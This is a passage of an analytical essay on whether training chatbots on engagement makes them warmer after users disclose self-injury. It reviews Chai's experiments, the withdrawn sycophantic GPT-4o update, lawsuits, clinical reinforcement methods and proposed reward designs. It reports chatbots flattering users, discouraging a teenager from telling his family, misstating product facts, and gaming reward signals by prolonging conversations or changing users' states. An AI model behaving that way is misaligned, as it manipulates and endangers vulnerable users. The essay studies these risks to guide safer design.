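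That result weakens the argument that training will reinforce replies because users rate them highly. A developer's scoring model also reflects other standards, so it may not give higher scores to the replies users like. The result is only partly reassuring, because the scoring model didn't give those replies lower scores either. The test concerned disempowerment, and a scoring model could neither reward nor penalise that while still rewarding extra tenderness towards people in distress.

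Signs of user vulnerability became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers think people may have grown more comfortable revealing vulnerability, as we would expect if chatbots rewarded disclosure. But more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have become rarer as models improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total.

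### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published an unusually direct test of engagement optimization in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company trained a small scoring model to predict how people would react to a reply. It didn't retrain the chatbot itself, but had it draft four replies to each message and send the one with the highest score.

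In the main comparison, researchers followed different groups of new users for 30 days as they got replies chosen for different predicted reactions. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot with no scoring model.

| Reaction the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
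| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Optimizing for engagement could therefore produce quite different chatbots, depending on which kind of engagement a company rewards. Another test selected for approval by choosing the replies most likely to earn the top rating of four stars. This had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points). Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the rating may have carried little information.

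Choosing among four drafts can substantially change how often a chatbot gives a certain kind of reply, but the effect is limited by how often it drafts that kind. Suppose half of its drafts are warm, whatever the user writes. If the scoring model always scores warm drafts higher after a harmful disclosure, the user gets a warm reply unless all four drafts are plain, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If warmth doesn't affect the scores elsewhere, other messages still get warm replies half the time. ΔP, the difference between these two rates of warm replies, then rises from zero to 0.44 without any change to the model that writes the drafts. But a kind of reply that appears in only one draft in a thousand could make up at most about four replies in a thousand.

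Irvine and colleagues didn't report what the chosen replies were like, so it is unclear from their results whether warmth contributed to the gains. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai, and suggest that Chai's engagement methods could have contributed. The timing and the behaviour fit this explanation, but such apps may also attract more vulnerable users or have weaker safeguards.

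Meta found users' reactions harder to use. Nie and colleagues tried to predict several reactions, including thumbs-down ratings and "love" emojis, but only predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up ratings were reliable enough to help select training examples. Their main reward still came from annotators. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. It could still learn a preference that annotators share, such as a liking for very tender replies to sad messages.

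### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

To update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI trained on user reactions and selected between versions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The last is the most relevant to someone in distress, although the account doesn't mention self-injury.

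The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

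Those signals apparently included return visits. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers had made many candidate versions. OpenAI kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and tested them on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and validate people, but the company released it anyway.

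Return visits were probably one reason OpenAI chose HH, but the evidence doesn't show that they were the deciding one. In its own account, OpenAI mentions patterns of use without saying which ones, and users also liked HH's replies better. The case is still a real example of how a company can select the version that does best on the user reactions it measures and miss a fault it doesn't measure.

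It is unclear from the episode which stage caused the sycophancy. Training on ratings may have produced it, and the user test may only have failed to stop it. Withdrawing HH also didn't remove the problem entirely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic.

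Commercial pressure also continued after OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, employees received a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement", and a company can pursue more users without making its chatbot more affectionate. But if people leave because a safer model feels cold, the company has an obvious reason to make it warmer again.

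### Lawsuits over suicide

By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

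A wrongful-death suit only alleges that the defendant is legally responsible for a death. A court could find OpenAI responsible because of dangerous advice or failed safeguards without making any finding about reinforcement. Adam's conversations about suicide also began before the HH update, so the update can't explain how they started. These cases concern suicide, not nonsuicidal self-injury.

According to the newspaper, the chatbot discouraged him from telling his family. Steering a person away from their family could make the chatbot's attention more important to them, which would be dangerous whether or not its affection had rewarded a disclosure.

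### The missing comparison

None of these experiments or company accounts measures whether training or selecting a model on engagement makes it warmer after disclosures of self-injury. Williams and colleagues measured encouragement of other harmful behaviour. Chai measured how long people talked and whether they returned. Nie and colleagues tracked the share of positive replies across all kinds of message combined.

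Some developers watch for user distress while training on user behaviour. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a well-being chatbot trained on a mixture of signals so that it was not rewarded for retention alone. A rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the experiment. This rule could catch a chatbot that was making people feel worse, but might miss one whose displays of affection gradually came to depend more on users sharing bad news.

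A developer could run the missing comparison without involving anyone in distress. The developer would compare two versions of a model, identical except that one was also trained on an engagement reward. Both would answer the same prepared messages about urges, injuries of different severity, equally painful troubles that involved no harm, and ordinary subjects. Raters who didn't know which version wrote each reply would score its tenderness separately from its agreement and practical help. If the engagement reward increased tenderness more after injuries than after equally painful troubles, that would be the first direct evidence for the mechanism.

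Researchers could use existing records to study the other half of the question, whether warmth holds people's attention more after such disclosures. Irvine and colleagues released data from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply and labelled with the number of messages the user sent afterwards. A researcher could compare how long people stayed after warm and plain replies to different kinds of message. As with the donated Character.AI logs, the comparison couldn't prove that warmth caused any difference, but it could suggest whether the engagement gap the argument depends on is large, small or in the opposite direction.

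## How clinicians give care without rewarding self-injury

Clinicians have long had to comfort people who self-injure, and some worried that comfort could make another injury more likely. Most of the procedures they developed change when patients get attention. Suppose a patient gets warm attention on 80% of occasions after an injury and on 20% of similar occasions without one. The difference between these rates, ΔP, is 0.6. Staff can remove this contingency by lowering the first rate or raising the second until the two match. If they raise the second to 80%, the patient gets far more attention than before, and none of it depends on injury. Staff can also respond most reliably when the patient does something safer, such as asking for company.

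### Withholding attention

In extinction, staff stop giving the attention that used to follow self-injury. This can work only if attention was the reinforcer, so behaviour analysts first try to identify the behaviour's function. If someone injures themselves to relieve distress, withholding attention deprives them of comfort, while the relief continues to reinforce the behaviour. Withholding attention is worse when someone self-injures to escape a demand, because a carer who walks away also ends the demand and so reinforces the self-injury.

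Even when staff have correctly identified the function of self-injury, withholding the reward may make the behaviour more frequent or more intense before it fades. Behaviour analysts call this an extinction burst. A burst of self-injury could be very dangerous, and it puts pressure on carers to give in. If they hold out through several mild injuries and then rush over after a severe one, they reward the severe one. Their attention also becomes intermittent, which may help the behaviour to last.

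There is little evidence on whether extinction, which means removing a supposed reinforcer, reduces NSSI. Bentley and colleagues noted in 2014 that researchers had largely not tested this. Because NSSI predicts later suicide attempts, a clinician who ignores an injury may be ignoring someone in growing danger. Whatever maintains the behaviour, the person may need medical care, and someone has to ask about suicidal intent. At most, clinicians could apply extinction to the extra warmth that follows an injury.

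### Attention on a schedule

In noncontingent reinforcement, staff give attention at set times, perhaps every few minutes, whatever the person has been doing. Someone who already gets plenty of attention has less reason to injure themselves to get more.

In 1993, Timothy Vollmer and colleagues compared two treatments for three women with developmental disabilities, after functional analyses had shown that attention maintained their self-injury. In one treatment, a therapist gave attention on a timer, very often at first and then less often. In the other, the therapist gave attention only when a woman had gone a set period without self-injury. Both treatments greatly reduced self-injury. Self-injury no longer brought attention in either treatment, so the experiment can't show how much the timed attention contributed on its own.

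The two treatments could still feel very different to a woman who kept injuring herself. She would continue to get attention on a timer under one, but could go without it under the other for as long as the injuries continued.

Behaviorist Book Club, a website for practitioners, summarizes a related experiment with three women whose self-injury was also sensitive to attention. The experiment tested two methods separately: rewarding periods without self-injury, and withholding attention after self-injury (extinction). The site advises practitioners to add extinction if self-injury stays high after three sessions of reward. Praise for safer behaviour may therefore have little effect while self-injury still gets attention.

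Staff can offer other things freely too. A "competing stimulus" is an object or activity that reduces a problem behaviour when it is available, usually by at least 80%. *Recent developments and future directions for competing stimulus assessments* (Breeman, Helvey and Greer, 2026) compares two earlier reviews of how often clinicians find one. Among published cases, assessments found at least one 92% of the time, compared with only 47% in a series that included every eligible assessment at an inpatient service. The gap is partly because the inpatient cases were harder to treat, but researchers may also be more likely to publish successes.

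In the inpatient series, the success rate was 60% when other people's responses maintained the behaviour and 36% when the behaviour had both social and automatic functions. The lower rate is a concern for NSSI, which often has more than one function. Attention that doesn't depend on self-injury might meet a person's wish for company but leave their need for relief unchanged.

Attention given on a schedule, regardless of behaviour, can come just after an injury and accidentally reward it. A person may also be in danger long before the next scheduled visit, and scheduled attention doesn't teach people how to get help when they need it.

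### Teaching a safer request

In differential reinforcement, clinicians give attention for an alternative behaviour and less for the harmful one. In functional communication training, the alternative is a request that brings the same result as the harmful behaviour. Carr and Durand (1985), in *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, developed a way to identify the situations in which children were most likely to have tantrums, become aggressive or injure themselves. They then treated four children with developmental disabilities by reinforcing communication that served the same function as the problem behaviour, which fell in all four.

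Carr and Durand proposed that some problem behaviour works as nonverbal communication. If a spoken request and a self-injury both bring an adult over, they have the same function, and strengthening one should weaken the other.

The request a child learns has to serve the same function as the behaviour it replaces. A child who wants schoolwork to stop would gain little from learning to ask for praise. *Functional communication training to reduce challenging behavior* describes three students whose behaviour helped them escape schoolwork. Attention also seemed to matter for one of them. Durand and Carr taught phrases for asking for help and for getting attention.

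Durand and Moskowitz report in *Functional Communication Training* that researchers published hundreds of successful demonstrations of the training over the following thirty years. That is a good record, but a count of published successes can't show how often the training fails. Much of the work also concerns children with disabilities, whose behaviour adults can see, so the results may not apply as well to adults who injure themselves in private.

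The approach fits Nock's account of escalation because it makes asking in words effective. But if asking for company brings it only half the time and an injury brings it every time, injury is still the more reliable way to get it. Staff who teach someone to ask and are then too busy to respond could leave that person worse off, because the safer way of asking has also failed. People who self-injure mainly for relief also need another way to feel better.

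### The 24-hour rule

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) teaches such coping skills and also tries to change when patients get attention. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed it for people who were repeatedly suicidal. According to Lawson and Farquharson's *First do no harm* (2025), Linehan came to believe that hospital staff had reinforced her own suicidal behaviour by trying to help her.

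Linehan's first attempts at treatment, in the 1970s, relied on changing behaviour. Clients found this invalidating and often withdrew, and some tried to end their lives. Linehan and colleagues then added validation and acceptance, but too much emphasis on acceptance left some clients feeling hopeless, so therapists now try to balance acceptance and change. A full programme includes weekly skills groups, individual therapy, telephone coaching and a consultation team that supports the therapists.

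Therapists encourage patients to call before they injure themselves. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* explains that people with this diagnosis, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, often find it hard to ask for help. On the call, the therapist assesses the risk of self-injury and suicide and helps the patient use a coping skill instead. Behavioral Tech's *Optimizing DBT Phone Coaching (Part 1)* says that calls are especially effective before a full crisis develops. Patients can also call to repair a disagreement with their therapist, so they don't need an emergency to make contact.

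According to Psychotherapy Academy's *The 24-hour rule in DBT*, therapists give no contact outside scheduled sessions for 24 hours after a suicide attempt or self-injury. Someone with an urge to self-injure at nine in the evening can phone for coaching immediately, but if they injure themselves first, they have to wait until the following evening. The rule rewards calling early with the therapist's time and temporarily withholds that time after an injury, which combines differential reinforcement with a limited form of extinction.

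The 24-hour rule limits coaching and comfort from one therapist, but it can't justify leaving someone in danger. According to The Carlat Report's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, somebody else fills in during that time so that the patient is never abandoned. That person still has to find out whether the patient needs urgent medical care or intends to die, and act on the answer.

One reason to doubt the rule is that it applies to patients regardless of what maintains their self-injury, including those who injure themselves for relief and would gain nothing from losing a call. Another is that it depends on patients being honest. Therapists usually learn about an injury from the patient, so a patient who badly wants to talk has a reason to hide it.

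Lawson and Farquharson interviewed eight clients and seven staff members about negative experiences of DBT. One client, Sophie, felt that being told to wait 24 hours was "a rejection" and said it "escalated" her self-injury. Another, Amanda, said she had tended not to call duty lines since DBT and no longer spoke up when she felt bad. The researchers sought out people with bad experiences, so the interviews can't show how common such effects are.

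Sophie's account is also hard to interpret. A supporter of the rule might call the escalation an extinction burst, which should pass, while a critic might say that rejection caused more distress and therefore more injuries. These explanations predict different outcomes over the following months, but a therapist who assumes it is a burst could mistake lasting harm for a stage of treatment.

One staff member in the same study couldn't offer telephone coaching because "the Trust doesn't give me a telephone". If a service kept the 24-hour rule without offering the calls, its patients would lose contact after an injury but couldn't gain extra contact by asking for help early.

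### Trials of the whole therapy

Trials generally support DBT as a package. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* describes a 2021 trial in which Asarnow and colleagues compared DBT with individual and group supportive therapy in 173 adolescents. After six months, 44.2% of the DBT group had stopped self-harming, compared with 27.3% of the supportive therapy group. Six months later, the figures were 49.3% and 29.7%. In a trial of 240 adults, six months of DBT reduced NSSI about as much as twelve months did.

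Mad in America's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy Reduces Self-Harm and Suicide Attempts* reports similar benefits, and less use of crisis services, from a meta-analysis of 18 trials. Lawson and Farquharson are more cautious. They cite a systematic review of 75 randomized trials that favoured DBT. But most of the trials were small with a high risk of bias, and researchers still dispute whether DBT works better than other therapies.

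None of these comparisons tested DBT with the 24-hour rule against DBT without it. Psychotherapy Academy says the rule doesn't apply to adolescents, so if Asarnow's therapists followed that practice, something else produced the benefit in the adolescent trial. That trial may even be evidence that the rule is unnecessary, though adults might respond differently. The success of DBT as a whole is therefore a poor reason to copy the rule.

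### Letters that asked for nothing

Caring contacts are brief messages of concern that arrive regardless of what the recipient does. The idea comes from an experiment reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001). Researchers identified 3,005 people admitted to psychiatric care at nine San Francisco hospitals between 1969 and 1974 with depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Thirty days after discharge, 843 of them had declined further treatment or dropped out. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of these to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

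The staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital sent 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and eventually every three months. In a typical letter, the staff wrote that they hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear from the patient. The researchers worded each letter differently, answered anything the patient had written back and avoided asking for information or action.

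| Deaths by suicide | Letters | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Within two years (estimated) | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Within five years | 3.9% (15 people) | 4.6% (21 people) |
| Within 15 years | 6.4% (25 people) | 5.7% (26 people) |

The two-year difference amounts to about one fewer suicide for every 53 people who received letters. It was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .043), which is used to detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of roughly .09, above the usual threshold. The difference over five years was not significant, and the groups' suicide rates had converged by the fourteenth year.

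About a quarter of the people in the letter group wrote back appreciatively. "You will never know what your little notes mean to me," one replied. Eleven asked for the letters to stop, and the researchers complied. Some patients or their families contacted the project for help returning to care, so the letters may have worked partly by making it easier to resume treatment.

The trial is encouraging evidence for giving attention that doesn't depend on harm, but it only compared letters with no letters. To test whether the schedule mattered, researchers would need a third group that received equally kind letters only after a crisis. The trial also measured suicide, which may respond differently from non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI).

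Later research is mixed. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, combined six trials with 6,218 participants. People who received the messages were less likely to attempt suicide within a year. For suicide deaths, and for emergency visits and hospital stays, the results were compatible with either benefit or harm. *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide*, which covers a wider range of support, found that suicides were about half as common with support (risk ratio 0.48), but found no significant reduction in attempts (0.88, 95% interval 0.73 to 1.07). Because suicide is rare, a few deaths can considerably change the estimates for suicide deaths.

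The newest meta-analysis is broader still. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, reviewed 36 trials of short therapies, calls, postcards and combinations of these:

| Outcome | Trials | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Another suicide attempt | 23 | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Suicidal thoughts | 15 | 0.20 SD lower (0.05 to 0.36) |
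| Self-harm | 4 | Odds ratio 0.66 (0.22 to 1.97) |
| Contact with mental health services | 6 | Odds ratio 2.25 (0.71 to 7.17) |

The first result is promising, but nearly half of the 36 trials tested short psychotherapies, so it doesn't show the effect of caring messages alone. It also weakened and lost statistical significance (0.84, interval 0.61 to 1.15) when the researchers adjusted for studies that might be missing from the literature, although they considered that adjustment unreliable here. The self-harm result is too uncertain to show whether the interventions helped. Only one trial measured NSSI, so the evidence for using caring contacts to reduce it is almost entirely indirect.

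*Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care*, from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, describes a trial that could be more informative about chatbots. Two groups each get 25 caring texts over a year, but only one can reply, and a follow-up specialist then texts back. Comparing the two groups should help show whether conversation adds anything to knowing that someone remembered them.

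### Safety help and affection

These procedures suggest treating safety, affection and interest as separate parts of a caring response. Help with safety should depend on how much danger the person is in, affection should stay steady, and interest can increase when the person copes with an urge or asks for help early.

| | After an injury | After resisting an urge | On an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
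| **Safety help** | Check for danger and arrange any care needed | Ask whether the danger has passed | None unless something suggests risk |
| **Affection** | Warm | Equally warm | Equally warm |
| **Extra interest** | In what help the person wants now | In how they got through it | In friends, plans and small successes |

No clinical trial has tested this exact combination, but each part has a rationale. An injury can't earn more affection if affection stays the same whether or not someone self-injures, and people don't have to prove that they deserve safety help when it depends on how much danger they are in.

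It is hard to give care without rewarding self-injury, because a safety check is also attention. Ten minutes of worried questions might be the longest conversation a lonely person has all week. Clinicians can reduce this effect by keeping the check calm and practical and by offering equally long conversations at other times. They can't safely shorten the check, because missing a suicidal crisis would be much worse than slightly reinforcing a disclosure.

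Disclosure is also difficult to respond to, because someone who says "I hurt myself last night" has reported harm and may also be asking for help. A clinician can respond to the honesty as warmly as they would to news of an urge or a miserable day, so that the patient has a reason to tell the truth but gets no extra affection for a worse injury.

Rewards for coping can also go too far. The Carlat Report's *Using DBT Skills in Everyday Clinical Practice* recommends walk-in hours and more frequent appointments so that patients get care before a crisis, which fits the split well. It also suggests reconsidering whether to admit patients after every injury, and offering voluntary admission to those who use their safety plans well. Early admission may help some people, but a hospital bed is safety help, and patients who can't follow a plan may need it more.

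### Where a chatbot differs

A chatbot could provide parts of this more easily than a clinic, because it can answer "I'm having a bad evening" at any hour. But constant conversation is far more contact than the caring-contact trials tested. Motto's patients got 24 letters in five years from a person who had spent hours interviewing them, and part of the comfort may have come from knowing that this person had chosen to write.

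Copying the 24-hour rule in a chatbot would be dangerous. A DBT therapist who steps back has colleagues, a scheduled next session and a plan the patient knows about. A chatbot that went quiet after a user disclosed self-injury might leave them with nobody. It can't visit the user or examine an injury, and if the user stops replying, it can't tell whether they have fallen asleep or need an ambulance. It should therefore offer safety help even when its information is uncertain, and help the user reach a person who can check on them.

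A chatbot also rarely has enough information to identify why someone self-injures. The functional analyses in Iwata's series took an average of 26 sessions, whereas a chatbot may have only one message. Extinction would therefore be risky, while steady affection depends much less on identifying the cause correctly. If attention maintains the behaviour, steady affection weakens the link between self-injury and attention. If relief maintains it, the user still gets some comfort. It is difficult for developers to write a training reward that produces this steadiness when users' reactions may favour other responses.

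## Reward designs that keep warmth and remove its dependence on harm

Developers can change what earns a reward, when they measure it, or how they choose between finished models. Most of the designs below are proposals that appear to be untested on companion chatbots. Hindsight feedback, in which raters learn how things turned out before they judge a reply, has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from shopping and similar advice. The worked examples reuse the illustrative numbers for engagement training, in which the share of warm replies rose from 50% to 88% after harmful disclosures and from 50% to 62% after other messages.

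### Leaving engagement out of the reward

The simplest design drops message counts, return visits and thumbs-up ratings from training. The model then maximizes

average Q(x,y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where Q(x,y) scores how helpful and safe reply y is as an answer to message x, and the second term again keeps the model close to its starting policy. If Q doesn't depend on warmth, both rates of warm replies stay at 0.50 and ΔP stays at zero. But the design can't undo a contingency that the model already has. If an earlier version had learned to reply warmly to 65% of harmful disclosures and 45% of other messages, ΔP would remain at 0.20.

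The people who supply Q can also reintroduce the problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that reviewers who compare single replies tend to choose the one that seems most supportive in the moment. If reviewers prefer tender replies most strongly when the user's message is sad, the model can learn to make its warmth contingent on sadness, even without engagement data.

A company that depends on engagement might prefer to remove it only from sensitive conversations:

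average [Q(x,y) + (1 − s(x)) × E(x,y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here s(x) is 1 if a classifier flags the message as sensitive and 0 otherwise. Engagement training still raises warmth after ordinary messages to 0.62, but warmth after flagged disclosures stays at 0.50. As a side effect, ΔP becomes −0.12, so the chatbot is colder to people in trouble than to everyone else.

Disclosures that the classifier misses would still get warm replies 88% of the time. A user who hinted at an injury could therefore get more affection than one who described it plainly, and might learn to hint. Training over whole conversations would also create an incentive for the model to steer people away from sensitive subjects, because flagged messages earn no engagement reward. Giving every flagged message the average engagement reward would weaken that incentive.

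No published study has tested how either version affects warmth after self-injury. Williams and colleagues tried filters, a related safeguard, but borderline harmful replies got past them.

Removing engagement from the reward also doesn't settle what the chatbot should do instead. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17, and proposed a design framework with four principles, including "ease of exit". In later guidance, Namvarpour and colleagues recommend warm replies that are honest about the chatbot not being human, and conversations that can end naturally. They also advise against implying that the chatbot has needs the user should meet. A developer could write these recommendations into Q, though the researchers derived them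 from teenagers' accounts and haven't tested them as a reward.

### Penalizing uneven warmth

A more direct approach is to charge the model for being warmer after harm than at other times:

average reward − λ × (W_H − W_O)²

The penalty is λ(W_H − W_O)², where W_H is the average warmth of replies to harmful disclosures, W_O is the average warmth of replies to ordinary messages, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With W_H at 0.88 and W_O at 0.62, the gap is 0.26 and the penalty is about 0.068λ. Halving the gap would cut the penalty to a quarter of that.

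This design is untested, and the model can close the gap in two ways, by becoming warmer in ordinary conversation or by becoming cooler after disclosures. If only one message in fifty is a harmful disclosure, becoming cooler gives up much less reward because it changes far fewer replies. The table shows what the best policy would do in the earlier example, where engagement is still part of the reward.

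| Strength of the penalty | Warmth after harmful disclosures | Warmth after other messages | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| λ = 0.1β | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| λ = β | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

The penalty removes the contingency almost entirely by taking warmth away from people who have disclosed harm. They still get more than the 0.50 they started with, but a developer worried about their comfort would also want a minimum level of warmth. The developer could set a target and penalize each rate that falls below it. A target of 0.88 for every message might irritate people who only want a recipe.

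It would help to compare harmful disclosures only with equally painful messages that mention no harm, and leave recipes out of it.

The penalty has to cover only affection, because safety help ought to vary with danger. Suppose the model checks on the user's safety after 95% of harmful disclosures and 1% of ordinary messages. If safety checks were included, the penalty for this gap of 0.94 would be about thirteen times the penalty for uneven affection. The model could reduce it by checking on fewer people in danger, or by adding crisis line numbers to ordinary replies, such as recipes. The scoring program therefore has to separate "I'm worried about you, are you safe right now?" into an expression of affection and a practical question, and count only the expression of affection.

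Separating a chatbot's warmth from the user's harmful behaviour may be hard to automate. A chatbot rewarded by an imperfect scorer could shift its affection into forms the scorer didn't count, such as longer replies or more follow-up questions.

Averages can also hide escalation. Suppose half of disclosures concern mild injuries and get warm replies 40% of the time, while the other half concern severe injuries and get them 84% of the time. The average is 62%, the same as for ordinary messages, so the penalty is zero even though severe injuries get warm replies far more often than mild ones. To prevent this, the developer would have to compare several levels of severity separately and would need enough examples of each.

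### Rewarding interest in coping and ordinary life

Differential reinforcement suggests adding a reward for attention to something better. A developer could keep affection even and train the model on

average [Q(x,y) + μ × c(x) × I(x,y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where c(x) is 1 if the user describes coping with an urge, asks for help early or talks about ordinary life, and I(x,y) is 1 if the reply shows real interest in it. If interested replies start at 50% everywhere and μ equals β, they rise to 73% after those messages and stay at 50% after harmful disclosures. The user then has something to gain by talking about a friend or a difficult evening they got through.

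The chatbot should show extra interest in ordinary life as well as in coping. If only coping earned that interest, a user would need an urge to cope with, and the chatbot could end up rewarding reports of urges. Even with both included, some people might claim to have coped when they hadn't, because the chatbot can't independently check.

The model could also exploit the reward. Over a long conversation, it might keep asking how someone resisted an urge, because each answer creates another chance to show interest. That would prolong the conversation and keep the person thinking about self-injury. The developer could limit how often one episode earns the reward and give full credit for interest in unrelated subjects. The developer would also need to protect replies to people who can't cope yet, as clinicians do when they keep safety help separate from rewards for progress.

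No published experiment appears to have trained a language model this way for self-injury. Anderson and colleagues propose a similar but broader idea, scoring single replies on features that psychologists link to well-being. These include whether a reply keeps emotional support separate from endorsement and whether it invites the user to consider someone else's perspective. They regard such scores as the least resource-intensive way to train for well-being, but say that researchers would first have to check them against outcomes that matter.

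### Waiting to see how things turn out

A user who enjoys a reply when it arrives may think differently about it a week later. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest is losing interest. Answering "They're probably just busy" is harmless once, but over several weeks it could delay an honest look at the relationship, and ratings of single replies would never penalize that delay.

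Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to bring later consequences into training. They argue that immediate ratings depend on what a person *expects* to happen, which the model can influence by sounding optimistic. Their method shows the rater a simulated outcome first:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. Another language model, acting as a "world model", works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needs.
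3. The simulated customer rates the conversation in light of that result.
4. Training makes the better-rated replies more probable.

In symbols, ordinary training rewards the average value V of an outcome o according to the user's beliefs, and hindsight training rewards its average value according to the world model:

foresight: average of V(o), with o drawn from what the user expects

hindsight: average of V(o), with o drawn from the world model

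The world model can be wrong without creating an incentive to deceive, provided its errors don't depend on how the chatbot described the product.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta, to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. When they trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their decisions fell. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings mostly corrected this.

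Liang and colleagues also gave 200 people shopping tasks, using one model trained on immediate ratings and one trained with hindsight. "Real value" in the table is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the buyer's need, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
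| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between the models. This is good evidence that delayed judgment can remove a fault that immediate satisfaction hides.

It is less clear that the method would work for emotional support. A user's state next week may depend directly on how the chatbot replied, whereas a television's resolution stays the same whatever the chatbot says about it. The world model would have to predict whether affection comforts this person or reinforces their disclosures, which researchers can't yet determine. Training on its predictions could give a developer false confidence. Hindsight training also did little to reduce sycophancy on a separate benchmark, where the score moved only from 0.685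 to 0.667.

A company could avoid relying on a simulation by asking users several days later whether they still endorsed a reply. Knox and colleagues explain the possible benefit with a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. The smoker would rate being given a cigarette highly at the time, but would give more weight to the wish to quit when asked later. But reinforcement can happen without a person noticing it, and a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may sincerely endorse its replies. Follow-ups would also miss people who have left the app.

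Well-being questionnaires measure something closer to the goal. Anderson and colleagues suggest opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later using established scales, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, initially only to evaluate models. Options that need more resources include using a program to predict a conversation's outcome from its early part and comparing whole conversations by the regret or clarity that followed. The program can use occasional survey results to give frequent feedback, but someone must first decide which outcome it should predict.

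Measurements of well-being would be noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot, a company would need about 6,300 people in each group. If one user in twenty answered the survey, the company would have to invite about 125,000 people per group. A company with a very popular chatbot might be able to compare versions this way, but the comparison wouldn't show which of several hundred replies had made the difference.

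It would also require a company to link conversations about self-injury to later records of a person's health. Anderson and colleagues accept that this could encourage surveillance and ask for minimal, privacy-preserving measures. They counter that companies already optimize for engagement without checking how that, too, may affect people's long-term well-being.

Rewarding an agent for delayed measures of users' wellbeing doesn't directly make its warmth independent of harmful behaviour. It would reduce warmth that depends on harm only if that warmth made users measurably worse off and the measure included the harm. A life-satisfaction score, for example, could miss a small increase in self-injury among a few users.

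### Removing the gain from changing the user

A chatbot trained for engagement can get more reward by distressing users if distressed users write more. In the earlier example, contingent warmth raised the chance of distress from 0.2 to 0.4 and messages from 13 to 16 a day. The developer could reward only the immediate response, so tomorrow's messages don't count. But this doesn't fully solve the problem. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting between programs could bring the incentive back, and Carroll and colleagues found that even short-sighted recommenders changed users' tastes.

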